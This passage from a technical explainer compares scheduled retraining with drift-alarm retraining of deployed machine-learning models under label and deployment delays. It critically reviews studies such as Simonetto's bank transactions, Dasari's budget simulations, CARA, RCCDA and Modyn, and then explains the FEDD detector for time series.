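Retraining twice as often saves only 7.5 days, and even daily retraining saves less than 15. Halving the deployment delay saves about as much as daily retraining, without training any more models. Halving the window also saves time, but it leaves the model with half as much data. The owner has to weigh fresher data against more data, and the formula accounts only for freshness.

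### Replacing the schedule with an alarm

An alarm replaces the fixed period P with the time it takes to trigger the next retraining. An error-based detector can judge a new model only after that model has entered service and its labels have come back. If the detector then needs S days' worth of cases, the time from one training to the next is:

deployment delay + label delay + S

For the slow rise, S is about 99 days, so the team retrains about every 137 days. Replacing P/2 with half that interval gives an average staleness of about 136 days, compared with 83 for the monthly schedule. Even if the detector raised an alarm at the first label, the interval would be 38 days and the average staleness 87. With these delays, an error-based alarm cannot achieve average staleness as low as monthly retraining does when drift is steady. The team could shorten the interval by having each new model make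 unused predictions during validation, so the detector can start assessing it sooner.

An alarm works better for a single jump. The triggered model enters service on day 40. On a monthly schedule, the first model trained on any new cases enters service on day 53 on average, after 10 days for the first labels, 15 until the next training date and 28 for deployment. But the triggered model may be worse, because its training window contains only 2.4 days of new data, compared with an average of 15 for the scheduled model.

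### What the delays cost a bank

Simonetto and colleagues measured the effect of these delays on 1.09 million BGL BNP Paribas transactions spanning 5.6 years. The task was to predict whether to accept or refuse each transaction. They could not use the bank's own model, so they built a similar one following the bank's instructions, a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote). They trained it on the first 400,000 transactions and tested 16 ways of scheduling retraining on the rest, one periodic and 15 using detectors.

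In the simulation, each new model became available 38 days after the alarm. Error-based detectors paused during this time because they had no results from the new model to monitor. Data-based detectors kept running and could trigger another retraining. But working without labels gave them no advantage, because the new model's training data included cases up to the moment of the alarm, and those still needed labels.

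The score was the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures agreement between predicted and true labels. It is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for random guesses, and it is useful when one label is much rarer than the other. The best schedule scored 0.5909 without delays and 0.5871 with them. The researchers equate 0.01 with about 3,000 transactions, so the difference is about 1,100 transactions out of nearly 700,000.

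In the paper's abstract, Simonetto and colleagues report a much larger effect, stating that ignoring delays overestimates detectors' ability to reduce the damage from drift by "up to 39.86%". They do not show the calculation, but the figure fits the improvement over never retraining, which scored about 0.578. The best schedule improved on that score by about 0.013 without delays and 0.009 with them, and the first gain is about 40 percent larger than the second. The delays therefore removed more than a quarter of a small gain. The score itself fell by less than 1 percent, so the 39.86% cannot refer to it.

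The staleness formula helps explain why the loss was so small. The bank handled about 530 transactions a day, so a training window of 400,000 covers about two years. The data in that window is on average roughly 375 days old, and the delays add only 38. Simonetto and colleagues also tried a window of 50,000 transactions, or about three months, which makes the training data almost a year fresher on average. With delays, the smaller window lowered the score from 0.586 to 0.572, averaged over seven retraining periods. For this bank, the amount of training data mattered more than its age. With retraining every 20,000 transactions, one careful round of tuning the random forest's settings raised the score by about 0.02, roughly twice the benefit of the best retraining schedule with delays.

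The delays also changed which method scored highest, from Page–Hinkley without delays to HDDM_W with them. Simonetto and colleagues also looked for settings that achieved the best score for their number of retrainings. HDDM_W had two such settings without delays and 17 with them. When the researchers doubled the deployment delay without retuning the detectors, 16 of the 17 were still among the best, but when they halved it, only one was. A bank that speeds up its validation should therefore expect to retune its detector.

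The same delays hurt performance more on Electricity, a dataset of half-hourly prices from New South Wales. No schedule, including retraining every 10 days, did better than never retraining. The paper does not explain why, but prices may follow short-lived patterns that had passed by the time each new model entered service. The delays were also unrealistic for this task, because electricity prices are known almost at once. When labels took one day and deployment took nine, retraining triggered by error-based detectors beat keeping the original model if at least 12 retrainings were allowed. With fewer, keeping the original was still best.

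### The effect of late labels alone

Simonetto and colleagues always combined the label delay with a deployment delay. Csaba, Zhang and colleagues tested label delay alone in *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (NeurIPS 2024). Their image classifiers received a batch of new images, usually 128, at each time step and updated immediately with whatever labels had arrived. The four datasets were holiday-style photographs to match to places (CLOC), landmarks (CGLM), satellite images (FMoW) and American school yearbook portraits (Yearbook). The table shows accuracy on new images for label delays of up to 100 steps.

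| Dataset | No delay | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLOC | 20.3% | 15.8% | 12.8% | 11.7% |
| CGLM | 24.1% | 16.3% | 15.3% | 14.8% |
| FMoW | 63.0% | 60.5% | 57.8% | 55.6% |
| Yearbook | 97.0% | 92.0% | 76.5% | 63.0% |

Accuracy always fell as the label delay grew, but not in proportion to it. The first 10 steps of delay caused most of the loss on the landmarks, while longer delays caused most of it on the yearbook portraits. Men's appearance in the portraits changed sharply in the 1970s, and the classifier recovered quickly when labels were immediate but slowly when they were late.

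Csaba and colleagues then tested 12 existing methods that also learn from the newest images before their labels arrive. With the same amount of computing, none did better on the first three datasets than waiting for the labels. On the portraits, the best method gained up to about four points.

Their own method did better by reusing old labelled images. It predicts the label of each new image, then trains on the most similar-looking stored images with that label. With a delay of 100 steps, it raised accuracy on the landmarks from 14.8 to 22.9 percent, recovering 87 percent of the loss. It recovered only 16 percent on CLOC and very little on the portraits. This pattern makes sense if the mix of landmark images changed while their correct labels did not, because similar old images have outdated labels when the relation between images and labels changes.

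On the landmarks with a delay of 10 steps, training on randomly chosen older images instead of the newest labelled ones raised accuracy from 14.8 to 18.4 percent. Csaba and colleagues conclude that a classifier which concentrates on the latest labels overfits to a distribution that has already passed. Images of the same kind also tend to arrive in bursts, which makes overfitting more likely.

*When Does Oversampling Help?* (Awad and Sengar, 2026) relates label delay to drift width, the number of cases over which the labelling rule changes. The study used artificial streams of 100,000 cases with one rule change, either abrupt or spread over 10,000 cases, and label delays of 2,500, 10,000 and 20,000 cases. When the delay equals the drift width, the arriving labels reflect a mixture of the old and new rules, and when it is twice the width, the old rule has disappeared before the labels arrive.

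Performance at the time of prediction fell as the delay grew, with one small exception at the shortest delay. Whether the drift was abrupt or gradual made no clear difference, even though the same delays are far longer relative to an abrupt drift. The length of the delay therefore seems to have mattered more than its ratio to the drift width. Part of the loss may have been unrelated to drift, because the models appear to have started untrained. If so, a delay of 20,000 cases meant they had no labels for the first fifth of the stream.

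Awad and Sengar recovered most of the lost performance by predicting each case again shortly before its label arrived, when the model had learned from more cases. The later prediction helps only if the decision can wait. A bank, for example, cannot use it for a transaction it has already approved.

In *Performance measures for evolving predictions under delayed labelling classification*, Grzenda, Gomes and Bifet compared first predictions on the Electricity data with predictions made just before the labels arrived. The two differed widely in accuracy, and the most accurate method just before the labels arrived simply repeated the last known label. Published accuracy figures based only on these late predictions can make a model look much better than it was when someone had to rely on it.

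### Validation that waits for labels

The bank's 28-day deployment delay is fixed, but validation takes longer when it depends on new labels. Sadeghian and colleagues tested a system with this kind of validation on 13 streams, with labels arriving 800 cases late. Each new model has to pass two trials on live cases. In the first, it handles a fifth of the cases until 300 of its predictions have labels. In the second, it handles all cases until 600 predictions have labels.

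| Stage | Waiting for labels | Collecting cases | Total cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering training data | 800 | 1,890 | 2,690 |
| First trial | 800 | 1,500 | 2,300 |
| Second trial | 800 | 600 | 1,400 |
| Whole cycle | 2,400 | 3,990 | 6,390 |

The cycle is longer if the alarm takes more than 2,690 cases. It includes the label delay three times. Sadeghian and colleagues first estimated the cycle at 4,790 cases because they had left out the labels needed for the two trials. For a lender whose labels take a year to arrive, the same procedure would take more than three years.

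Such a cycle helps only if it finishes before the next change. On a stream of insect recordings with at least 25,497 cases between changes, the system did better than a simple method that retrains when triggered and deploys the new model immediately. In 25 of 30 runs on a stream whose rule reversed every 2,253 cases, the system did slightly worse than never retraining.

Sadeghian and colleagues conclude that the effect of shortening the label delay depends on the stream. They scored their system by the number of correct predictions minus penalties for retraining, alerts and rollbacks. When they removed the delay, the score rose by an average of about 1,800 on four streams but fell by about 21,000 on two insect streams, equal to about 5 percent of their cases. Earlier labels change the timing of the alarms, the data available for training and the outcome of each trial, so the system may end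 up with different models.

Removing the trials raised the score on 11 of the 13 streams, partly because it saved time and partly because the trials had rejected many models that would have improved accuracy. It made the result worse on the stream with frequent reversals. In this comparison, the penalty for a retraining was no greater than for one wrong prediction, and all errors counted equally. A bank that fears one disastrous model more than many ordinary errors could still have good reason to keep its validation period.

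## Retraining on an alarm or on a schedule

Given the bank's delays, retraining on an error-based alarm cannot keep a model as up to date under steady drift as retraining every month can. But that comparison leaves out the cost of retraining. If an owner can afford to retrain only a few times, waiting for an alarm might work better, because it could save those retrainings for when the data change. Dasari tested this in August 2026 with 3,933 simulated runs.

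### Three policies on a fixed budget

The main streams had 10,000 cases each, and the labelling rule changed at case 5,000. The change was abrupt, gradual (spread over 1,000 cases) or recurring, with the rule switching back and forth every 1,000 cases. Each policy could retrain the model 5, 10 or 20 times in total. The periodic policy retrained at even intervals. The error-threshold policy retrained when the error rate over the last 200 cases passed 27 percent, and the third policy retrained when ADWIN raised an alarm. In the main runs, a new model took 11 to 520 cases to enter service, and no policy could start another retraining until it did.

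The table shows accuracy after the change for models that stayed frozen between retrainings, averaged over budgets and delays.

| Policy | Abrupt | Gradual | Recurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic | 0.703 | 0.712 | 0.560 |
| Error threshold | 0.618 | 0.614 | 0.601 |
| ADWIN | 0.614 | 0.552 | 0.578 |
| No retraining | 0.489 | 0.501 | 0.525 |

Retraining on a schedule clearly outperformed retraining on an alarm for abrupt and gradual drift, and the difference was largest for gradual drift. Both differences remained statistically significant after Dasari corrected for multiple comparisons.

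Dasari repeated the test on LUFlow, a set of network-traffic records labelled benign or malicious, and on LendingClub loans, adding the same three patterns of drift. On LUFlow with gradual drift, the schedule reached 90.1 percent, the error threshold 77.1 and ADWIN 76.6. The results on the loans, averaged over all three patterns, were much closer, with the schedule at 70.4 percent, the error threshold at 66.7 and ADWIN at 69.2. Each real dataset supplied only three streams, so these results are weaker evidence than those from the simulation.

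### How the alarms misspent the budget

The error-threshold policy usually ran out of retrainings too early. With the shortest delay, it retrained an average of 11.7 times before the change and never after it. The three budgets also average 11.7, so it had used its whole budget in every run when the drift began. Its accuracy after an abrupt change was then 49.3 percent, about the same as with no retraining.

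The 27 percent threshold was too close to the normal error rate of 23.8 percent. Over 200 cases, the measured rate has a standard error of about 3 points, so the threshold was only about one standard error above normal, and a stable model would exceed it by chance about a seventh of the time. Dasari had chosen the threshold to give at most one false alarm before the drift, but a setting that met this goal on one random stream raised repeated false alarms on another.

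The error threshold worked much better when deployment was slower. With a delay of 520 cases, its accuracy after an abrupt change rose to 71.7 percent, about the same as the schedule's. The delay stopped it from retraining repeatedly on the same noise, which left an average of 4.2 retrainings for after the change. An owner could get the same benefit by setting a minimum gap between retrainings. The threshold's poor average therefore reflects how it used a limited number of retrainings more than whether error rates are useful for deciding when to retrain.

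ADWIN, by contrast, retrained too rarely under gradual drift, using only 30 percent of its budget. Each of its retrainings raised accuracy by about 1.5 points, compared with at least 1.8 for each scheduled retraining.

This failure seems to conflict with the earlier calculation, in which ADWIN detected a slow drift almost as fast as possible. That calculation gave ADWIN a long stable record, whereas Dasari set its window to 500 cases. If this setting is a cap, the error rates in the two halves of the window must differ by more than 20 percentage points to trigger an alarm. The frozen model's error rate rose by roughly 26 points over 1,000 cases, so the two halves would differ by only about 6.5 points. With all 5,000 earlier cases in the window, the same rule would trigger an alarm about 830 cases into the drift. The cap may therefore explain most of the failure.

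Retrainings in progress also blocked later ones. A budget of 20 means one retraining every 500 cases, but at the longest delay each took 520, so every second scheduled retraining was skipped and only about 10 took place. Across all budgets at that delay, the schedule used 83 percent of its allowed retrainings, the error threshold 77 percent and ADWIN 23 percent. The schedule's accuracy fell by less than a point under abrupt or gradual drift, so the skipped retrainings would have added little accuracy there. A team that can train several models at once would avoid the problem.

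Some features of the test put the alarms at a disadvantage. Dasari tuned them only on abrupt drift, and unused retrainings earned no credit. Every stream also contained a large change, so the test had no stable stream, where a schedule would waste its whole budget. Labels arrived immediately, which helped the alarms, since late labels would delay them further. The model was a simple linear classifier, and a larger model might behave differently.

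### When the schedule has no advantage

The choice of policy hardly mattered when the model also learned from every new label. On the simulated streams, all three policies and the one that never retrained scored between 77.1 and 77.4 percent. Across all three datasets, none of Dasari's 54 comparisons between pairs of policies showed a difference of practical importance, whereas 44 did with frozen models. By the time a policy retrained the model, the small updates had already adapted it. Learning from every label requires prompt labels and an organisation that allows live updates, which the bank described earlier does not.

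Under recurring drift, both alarms did slightly better than the schedule, but the error threshold's lead of 4.1 points was not statistically significant. Part of that lead may be due to a coincidence of timing. With a budget of 10, the schedule retrains every 1,000 cases, and the rule also switches every 1,000 cases. If both intervals are measured from the start of the stream, each new model learns the rule that has just ended.

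Dasari also considered IEEE-CIS, a set of 590,000 card transactions, but rejected it because the model did not consistently get worse. Between the first and second halves of the data, 190 of 428 input features had shifted by a statistically significant amount, though in samples this large even tiny shifts can be significant. An owner who retrained whenever inputs shifted would have retrained here for no clear benefit.

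ADWIN, an error-based alarm, was no better on these data. It used its whole budget on false alarms in 51 of 54 trial configurations. Dasari attributes this to the rarity of fraud, which makes up 3.5 percent of transactions. Rarity alone should not cause this, since ADWIN's false-alarm guarantee holds at any constant error rate if errors are independent. Errors would not be independent if fraud arrived in bursts.

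### Eleven streams with and without drift detection

Gower-Winter and colleagues compared 22 methods on eleven real or partly real data streams, with no limit on retraining. They attached four detectors to two simple classifiers, naive Bayes and a Hoeffding tree, and restarted the classifier after each alarm. They also restarted the same classifiers at fixed intervals, usually every 60 cases. Finally, they retrained ordinary random forests, which are not designed for streams, on a schedule.

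The table shows accuracy on three of the streams, and each method's median rank over all eleven.

| Method | Electricity | Insects, abrupt drift | Insects, gradual drift | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, never restarted | 76.3% | 53.6% | 46.5% | 17 |
| Naive Bayes, restarted by ADWIN | 82.3% | 63.2% | 52.6% | 16 |
| Naive Bayes, restarted on schedule | 86.3% | 54.2% | 39.2% | 12 |
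| Random forest, never retrained | 62.6% | 55.8% | 19.3% | 14 |
| Random forest, scheduled, latest batch | 81.9% | 69.8% | 58.4% | 4 |
| Random forest, scheduled, all past data | 78.2% | 63.2% | 55.0% | 3 |
| Adaptive Random Forest | 88.3% | 71.4% | 58.7% | 2 |

Adaptive Random Forest, which uses detectors to replace individual trees, ranked best. But it could learn after every case, while the scheduled forests had to wait for a batch of 50 to 5,000 cases. When Gower-Winter and colleagues made it wait for batches too, at least one of the two scheduled forests beat it on every stream. An owner would have to know in advance which one to use, because the forest trained on all past data beat Adaptive Random Forest on only eight streams and the one trained on the latest batch on only seven.

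Gower-Winter and colleagues conclude that the type of classifier often matters more than drift detection. Their results support this, but are less useful for comparing alarms with schedules because they include no ordinary random forest that retrains on an alarm. Scheduled restarts beat ADWIN on eight of eleven streams when both used naive Bayes, and on five when both used the Hoeffding tree. The schedule did worst on the insect streams, where restarting every 60 cases left the classifier very little data for learning to distinguish six classes.

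The forests also succeeded because they retrained often. Retraining every 50 cases means retraining about 900 times on Electricity. That takes little compute on a small dataset, but few owners would pay to validate a model 900 times.

### Choosing an interval from the costs

If drift is steady, a model's owner can calculate the best retraining schedule. In the running example, the model handles 100,000 cases a year, and its error rate rises by five percentage points for each year it goes without retraining. Suppose the owner retrains every P years, and each retraining costs as much as R errors.

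1. As in the staleness formula, the interval adds P/2 to the average staleness. This causes 0.05 × 100,000 × P/2, or 2,500P, extra errors a year.
2. Retraining costs the equivalent of R/P errors a year.
3. The total, 2,500P + R/P, is lowest when P = √(R/2,500).

If a retraining costs as much as 100 errors, the best interval is 0.2 years, or 73 days. An interval twice or half as long raises the total cost by only 25 percent. An alarm does not help here because the owner already knows the rate of drift. Alarms and forecasts can help only when the rate varies or is unknown, and several methods for those cases try to weigh the cost of retraining against the cost of errors.

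*Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) presents CARA, a method that uses a model's recent errors to estimate the cost of keeping it instead of retraining. CARA gives the most weight to errors on cases similar to those the model now has to predict. A firm that values mansions, for example, has little reason to retrain when only the price of studio flats changes. CARA retrains the model when the estimated cost passes a threshold tuned on past data.

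CARA retrained far less often than detectors on two of three real datasets, but was less accurate. On Electricity, it averaged 2.4 retrainings and 68 percent accuracy, compared with 20 retrainings and 72 percent accuracy for ADWIN. On a dataset of forest types, it averaged 17 retrainings and 66 percent accuracy, compared with 43 retrainings and 80 percent accuracy. On flight delays, DDM matched CARA's 60 percent accuracy with 11 retrainings instead of 28. These figures are averages over many assumed retraining costs, including some high enough that accepting lower accuracy is the right choice.

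### Forecasting whether a new model will pay off

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, forecast the errors of future models as well as the current one. They divide time into periods and minimise:

total cost = α × (number of retrainings) + (sum of the error rates in each period)

The ratio α is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong. If α is 0.1 and eight periods remain, retraining is worthwhile when it lowers the error rate by an average of more than 1.25 percentage points per period. If α is 0.9, the average reduction must exceed 11.25 points.

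The method works as follows.

1. From past data, collect the error rate of each earlier model in each later period.
2. Fit a regression that predicts this error rate from the model's training date, the date of use, the gap between them and a summary of how the data have shifted.
3. Forecast a range of total costs for retraining now and for keeping the current model.
4. Retrain if the 95th percentile of the first range is below that of the second.

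Step 4 compares bad outcomes instead of average ones, which guards against unreliable forecasts. Regol and colleagues also prove that the best plan over T periods has at most T − √(α/L) retrainings, where L is the largest difference in error rate between two successive models on the same data. The limit is loose. With eight periods, α at 0.9 and L at 0.05, it allows up to three retrainings.

Over a range of α values, the method had the lowest cost on six of seven datasets, and CARA was slightly better on the seventh. The method's advantage over the next best was 18 percent on wildlife photographs and 5 percent on Electricity, but under 1 percent on three other datasets. In the table, which gives details for Electricity, "best possible" is a plan made with full knowledge of the future.

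| Method | Retrainings, α = 0.1 | Accuracy | Total cost | Retrainings, α = 0.9 | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN (5% level) | 1.0 | 70% | 2.47 | 1.0 | 70% | 3.27 |
| CARA | 0.33 | 66% | 2.73 | 0 | 65% | 2.78 |
| Forecasting method | 2.5 | 75% | 2.24 | 0.1 | 68% | 2.69 |
| Best possible | 5.6 | 83% | 1.93 | 0 | 66% | 2.68 |

ADWIN does not factor in the cost of retraining, so it retrained once on average whether that cost was low or high. The forecasting method adjusted in the right direction, but its narrow advantage over CARA at the higher cost means little. CARA and the best possible plan both never retrained at that cost, so their costs would be equal on identical data, yet they differ by 0.10.

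At the lower cost, the forecasting method retrained less than half as often as it should have. The costs imply eight periods. If retraining in every period also gave 83 percent accuracy, the total cost would be 0.8 + 8 × 0.17, or 2.16, which is lower than the method's 2.24. The main comparison does not include a schedule that retrains every period.

### Budgets that refill

In Dasari's test, a false alarm permanently used up a retraining. *RCCDA* (Piaseczny, Shisher and colleagues, 2025) instead limits average resource use per time step and aims to minimise the model's average loss within that limit.

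The method keeps a running debt, Q, which starts at zero. If an update costs λ and the owner allows an average of b per step, then after each step:

Q_new = max(0, Q_old + (λ if the model was updated) − b)

The model is due an update when V × G is greater than λQ + λ²/2 − λb. G is the estimated benefit of updating, and V is the weight the owner gives to accuracy relative to cost. In the experiments, G was a weighted sum of two differences, one between the current loss and the lowest loss so far, and the other between the current loss and the previous one.

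Suppose an update uses 1 unit of the budget and the allowance is 0.1 per step. With no debt, V × G has to exceed 0.4 to trigger an update. Just after an update, the debt is 0.9 and the threshold is 1.3, which falls back to 0.4 over the next nine steps. A false alarm therefore makes the next update harder to trigger for a while but cannot use up the budget. Because the loss is compared with its lowest past value, a slow decline in performance also adds up in the comparison, as it does with a fixed reference window.

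Piaseczny and colleagues prove that average spending converges to the limit if the estimate of the benefit is perfect. In their experiments, spending also approached the limit with the estimate they actually used.

They tested the method on images whose style or source changed over 250 steps, and allowed updates in a tenth of the steps. The table shows average accuracy. Burst and Spikes are mostly fast changes, while Step and Wave bring in new images slowly.

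| Dataset and policy | Burst | Spikes | Step | Wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (pictures), RCCDA | 72.8% | 73.0% | 72.0% | 67.0% |
| PACS, periodic | 65.1% | 55.3% | 65.5% | 61.0% |
| DigitsDG (digits), RCCDA | 77.6% | 74.3% | 74.6% | 65.0% |
| DigitsDG, periodic | 69.8% | 68.1% | 72.7% | 63.5% |

RCCDA did best in every case, but on the digits its lead over the schedule was only 1.5 to 1.9 points under slow drift, much less than the variation between runs. Piaseczny and colleagues suggest that update timing may matter less when drift is slow. Updates in this test were brief extra training that took effect at once, based on a loss the system could always measure. Reacting quickly would help less with a 38-day delay like the bank's.

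### A policy that learns from delayed labels

Valli V and Ji, in *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (November 2026), use a contextual bandit to learn when to update a model. This method chooses an action based on a description of the current situation and learns from the reward that follows. Here, the choice is between updating the model and waiting.

The reward is the change in the model's performance, minus the computing time and a penalty for updating. Waiting earns a small bonus when measured drift is low. For a situation described by the numbers x, the program chooses the action with the higher score:

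score = estimated reward + 0.25 × √(xᵀA⁻¹x)

The matrix A summarises the situations in which the program has tried that action. The second term is large in unfamiliar situations, so the program sometimes tries an action to learn that action's effect.

The test was to predict which of 120,000 flights, processed in batches of 200, would arrive more than 15 minutes late. The bandit updated the model after 1.6 percent of batches, or about nine times. Its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged flights that were late) and recall (the share of late flights it flagged), was 0.207. Updating every tenth batch scored 0.172, and updating when drift passed a threshold scored 0.155. Valli V and Ji also tested a schedule with about as many updates as the bandit, which separates the effect of good timing from that of infrequent updating. They report that the bandit did better than this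 schedule too.

But the underlying model did barely better than guessing, which gives a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on late and punctual flights) of 0.5. The model's balanced accuracy was 0.506 with the bandit and 0.509 with the ten-batch schedule. About 17.5 percent of flights were late, so predicting that every flight would be late gives an F1 score of 0.298, well above the bandit's. The bandit's advantage may therefore come largely from flagging more flights as late.

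This also limits what we can conclude from the result on late labels. When labels arrived up to ten batches late, the bandit made about as many updates, and its F1 score rose slightly, from 0.206 to 0.223. Late labels can do little harm to a model that gains little from labels. The policy saved about two seconds of computing time over the whole stream, so the test does not show how it would handle retraining that takes a lot of computing time.

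In a separate test, rewarding the retraining policy for accuracy instead of F1 raised the number of updates from about 8 to 169 and lowered the F1 score. Whatever the quality of the model, an owner who uses such a policy has to set the reward as carefully as a threshold.

### What triggers can save

The main argument for retraining on an alarm is that it can give similar accuracy to a schedule with fewer retrainings. *Modyn* (Böther et al., 2023) tested this on school yearbook portraits from 1930 to 2013. Retraining every year took 75 retrainings and gave an average accuracy of 93.1 percent. Retraining only when a detector found an unusually large shift in the images took 14 and gave 92.7 percent.

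Much of this saving came from retraining less often, which a schedule can also do. Retraining every three years gave 92.8 percent with 26 retrainings, and every five years gave 92.4 percent with about 15. The detector's timing therefore added about 0.3 percentage points compared with a schedule that retrained about as often. However, the detector produced a suitable frequency without anyone having to choose an interval.

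Böther et al. also classified about two million scientific paper titles, a task on which accuracy declined slowly. The same kind of detector triggered 30 retrainings and gave 73.8 percent accuracy, counting a prediction as correct if either of the model's top two guesses was right. A trigger based on accuracy was very sensitive to its threshold, causing 12 retrainings at 70 percent and 154 at 75 percent.

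Other studies report similar savings. At the bank ING, *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) found that drift-triggered retraining halved the number of retrainings and gave better forecasts for half of the series. In *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (2025), classifiers retrained only on detected drift did about as well as those retrained at every interval. But *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025) found that retraining less often, without a detector, cut computing costs with no significant loss of accuracy.

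The savings also depend on choosing the right detector. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (Poenaru-Olaru, Sallou and colleagues, 2025) measured the energy used to maintain three models that predict failures in data centres. All the detectors compared inputs with the same statistical test but used different sets of features. With the best detector for each dataset, triggered retraining had similar accuracy to periodic retraining and used about 44 percent less energy for Alibaba's computing jobs, 8 percent less for Google's and 6 percent less for Backblaze's hard drives.

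The detector that was best for Google's jobs never raised an alarm on Alibaba's, where the model's score ended at least 4 percent below the others. The detector that was best for the other two datasets raised so many alarms on Google's jobs that it used more energy than retraining on a schedule. Running a detector took less than 4 percent of the energy, so almost all the harm from choosing a poor detector came from missed or unnecessary retrainings.

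Retraining on an alarm has its clearest advantage over retraining on a schedule when the data is stable. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) ran a simulation, with a plan fixed in advance, that included 30 stable streams. On these, the triggered system never retrained, while the scheduled system retrained three times. On streams where drift harmed the model, the triggered system reacted late and did no better than the scheduled one. An owner could combine the two by setting a long maximum interval between retrainings and letting alarms trigger earlier ones. Dasari proposes such a hybrid for future work but has not tested it.

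## Detectors built for time series

A time series is a sequence of measurements at regular intervals, such as the hourly load on a server's processor. Many deployed models are forecasters, which predict later values of a series from earlier ones. Forecasters go out of date like other models, but most ordinary drift detectors work poorly on them because the detectors' thresholds assume that successive cases are independent.

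### Why ordinary detectors misfire

Neighbouring values in a series tend to be similar (autocorrelation). Suppose the correlation between one hour's load and the next is 0.9, and it shrinks by the same factor with each further hour. The variance of a long window's average is then (1 + 0.9) / (1 − 0.9), or 19, times what it would be if the values were independent. Two weeks of hourly data contain 336 values, but they give an estimate of the average only as precise as one from about 18 independent values. If a detector designed for independent values compares neighbouring two-week windows at three standard errors, it gives a false alarm in nearly half of its checks, instead of one in 370. Even with a correlation of 0.5, about one check in 12 gives a false alarm.

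Trends and seasonal patterns cause more false alarms. A bank's servers may be busy on weekdays and quiet at weekends, so a detector with short windows could raise an alarm every Saturday. A forecasting model that has the day of the week as an input predicts the quiet weekends correctly and needs no retraining. In *An Adaptive Learning System for Time Series Forecasting*, Cavalcante (2017) gives this as a main reason to study drift in time series separately, since regular changes in the data do not necessarily require a new model but can hinder the detection of changes that do.

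An owner can cancel out a weekly pattern by making every window a whole number of weeks long. A yearly pattern would need windows of whole years, which few owners can wait for. An owner can also estimate the trend and seasonal pattern, subtract them, and test what remains for a change in mean or variance. Cavalcante objects that this method misses important changes, such as a change in the trend's behaviour or a seasonal pattern that appears or disappears.

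Monitoring the forecaster's errors avoids some of these problems, because a good forecast already accounts for trend and season. But Cavalcante notes that in practice the errors are correlated too, even before any drift. For long forecasts, this correlation is unavoidable. Two 96-hour forecasts made an hour apart share 95 hours, so if one is poor, the other almost certainly is too.

### What a series offers in return

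A forecasting model gets its labels automatically. The true values for a two-week forecast are all known two weeks later, so the label delay equals the length of the forecast.

A series that a model forecasts from its own past has a second advantage. If the model predicts x_t, the value at time t, from x_(t−1), the label at one step is the input at the next. A change in P(Y|X) therefore changes how successive inputs relate to each other. The invisibility argument does not apply here, because it requires the distribution of the whole input sequence to stay fixed.

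Suppose each value is 0.8 times the previous one plus random noise with a variance of 0.36, and the multiplier then switches to −0.8.

| Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the series | 0 | 0 |
| Variance of the series | 1 | 1 |
| Correlation between neighbouring values | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Share of values that are peaks or troughs | 53% | 86% |
| Old model's mean squared error | 0.36 | 2.92 |

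A histogram of the values looks the same before and after the change, so a detector that compares histograms misses it. Yet the old model's mean squared error becomes eight times as large, and exceeds the error of 1 that a constant forecast of zero would give. The change is easy to detect from the correlation between neighbouring values, since an estimate from 100 values has a standard error of only about 0.06.

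Cavalcante relies on this advantage, arguing that inputs and targets come from the same process, so a change in the targets will always show in the inputs after some delay. That argument weakens when the model also uses outside inputs. Suppose a model forecasts electricity demand from temperature, and demand is high on cold days because people heat their homes with electricity. If air conditioning later becomes more important than heating, demand will be high on hot days instead. If cold and hot spells are equally common and last equally long, the demand series could have the same mean, variance and autocorrelation as before, and the temperature series would be unchanged. To detect the change, the owner would have to monitor the relation between temperature and demand.

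### How FEDD works

Rodolfo Cavalcante, Leandro Minku and Adriano Oliveira introduced FEDD (Feature Extraction for Explicit Concept Drift Detection) in 2016. It summarises a stretch of a time series with eight kinds of feature and monitors how far those features move from their earlier values.

| Feature | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Variance | How widely the values spread |
| Skewness | Whether the values spread further above or below the mean |
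| Kurtosis | How prone the series is to extreme values |
| Turning-point rate | Share of values that are higher or lower than both neighbours |
| Autocorrelation | Correlation between values k steps apart |
| Partial autocorrelation | The same, after removing the effect of the values in between |
| Bicorrelation | Average product of three values, at times t, t + k and t + 2k |
| Mutual information | How much one value reveals about the value k steps away, including through curved relations |

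FEDD then works as follows.

1. Compute the features of a reference window and store them as a list of numbers, a.
2. Compute the same features for the current window, giving a second list, b. The current window moves forward by one value at a time.
3. Measure the cosine distance between the lists, d = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|). It is zero when the features are in the same proportions.
4. Update a moving average of the distances in which recent ones count most: Z_new = (1 − λ) Z_old + λd. A larger λ gives the latest distance more weight.
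5. Raise an alarm if Z exceeds the normal average distance by more than C of its standard errors, where C is a number the owner chooses.
6. After an alarm, discard the reference window, wait for enough new values to fill another, and start again.

Unlike a detector with a rolling reference window, FEDD keeps the same reference until it raises an alarm, so a slow change in the features can add up.

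Overlapping windows reintroduce correlation in step 5. The usual formula for the standard error of Z is σ√(λ / (2 − λ)), where σ is the standard deviation of the distances. With λ at 0.2, that is a third of σ. But the formula assumes independent distances, and two successive two-week windows of hourly data share 335 of their 336 values. If the distances hardly vary over the memory of the moving average, the true standard error is close to σ, so a threshold set at three of the formula's standard errors is only about one true standard error. An owner therefore has to tune C on past data.

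The units of measurement can also change how much each feature counts in the distance. Expressing a load as 50 percent instead of 0.5 multiplies the variance by 10,000 and the bicorrelation by a million but leaves the autocorrelation unchanged. The owner can avoid this by first putting the series on a standard scale.

In the 2017 thesis, Cavalcante extended the method to 11 kinds of feature, represented by 23 numbers, including autocorrelations at the first five lags. The new features include the strength of the trend and of the seasonal pattern. The extended version uses a correlation-based distance instead of cosine distance, and gives more weight to features that have been steady so far. Cavalcante reasoned that if a seasonal pattern appears in a series that has never had one, that is strong evidence of drift.

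### Slow changes in level

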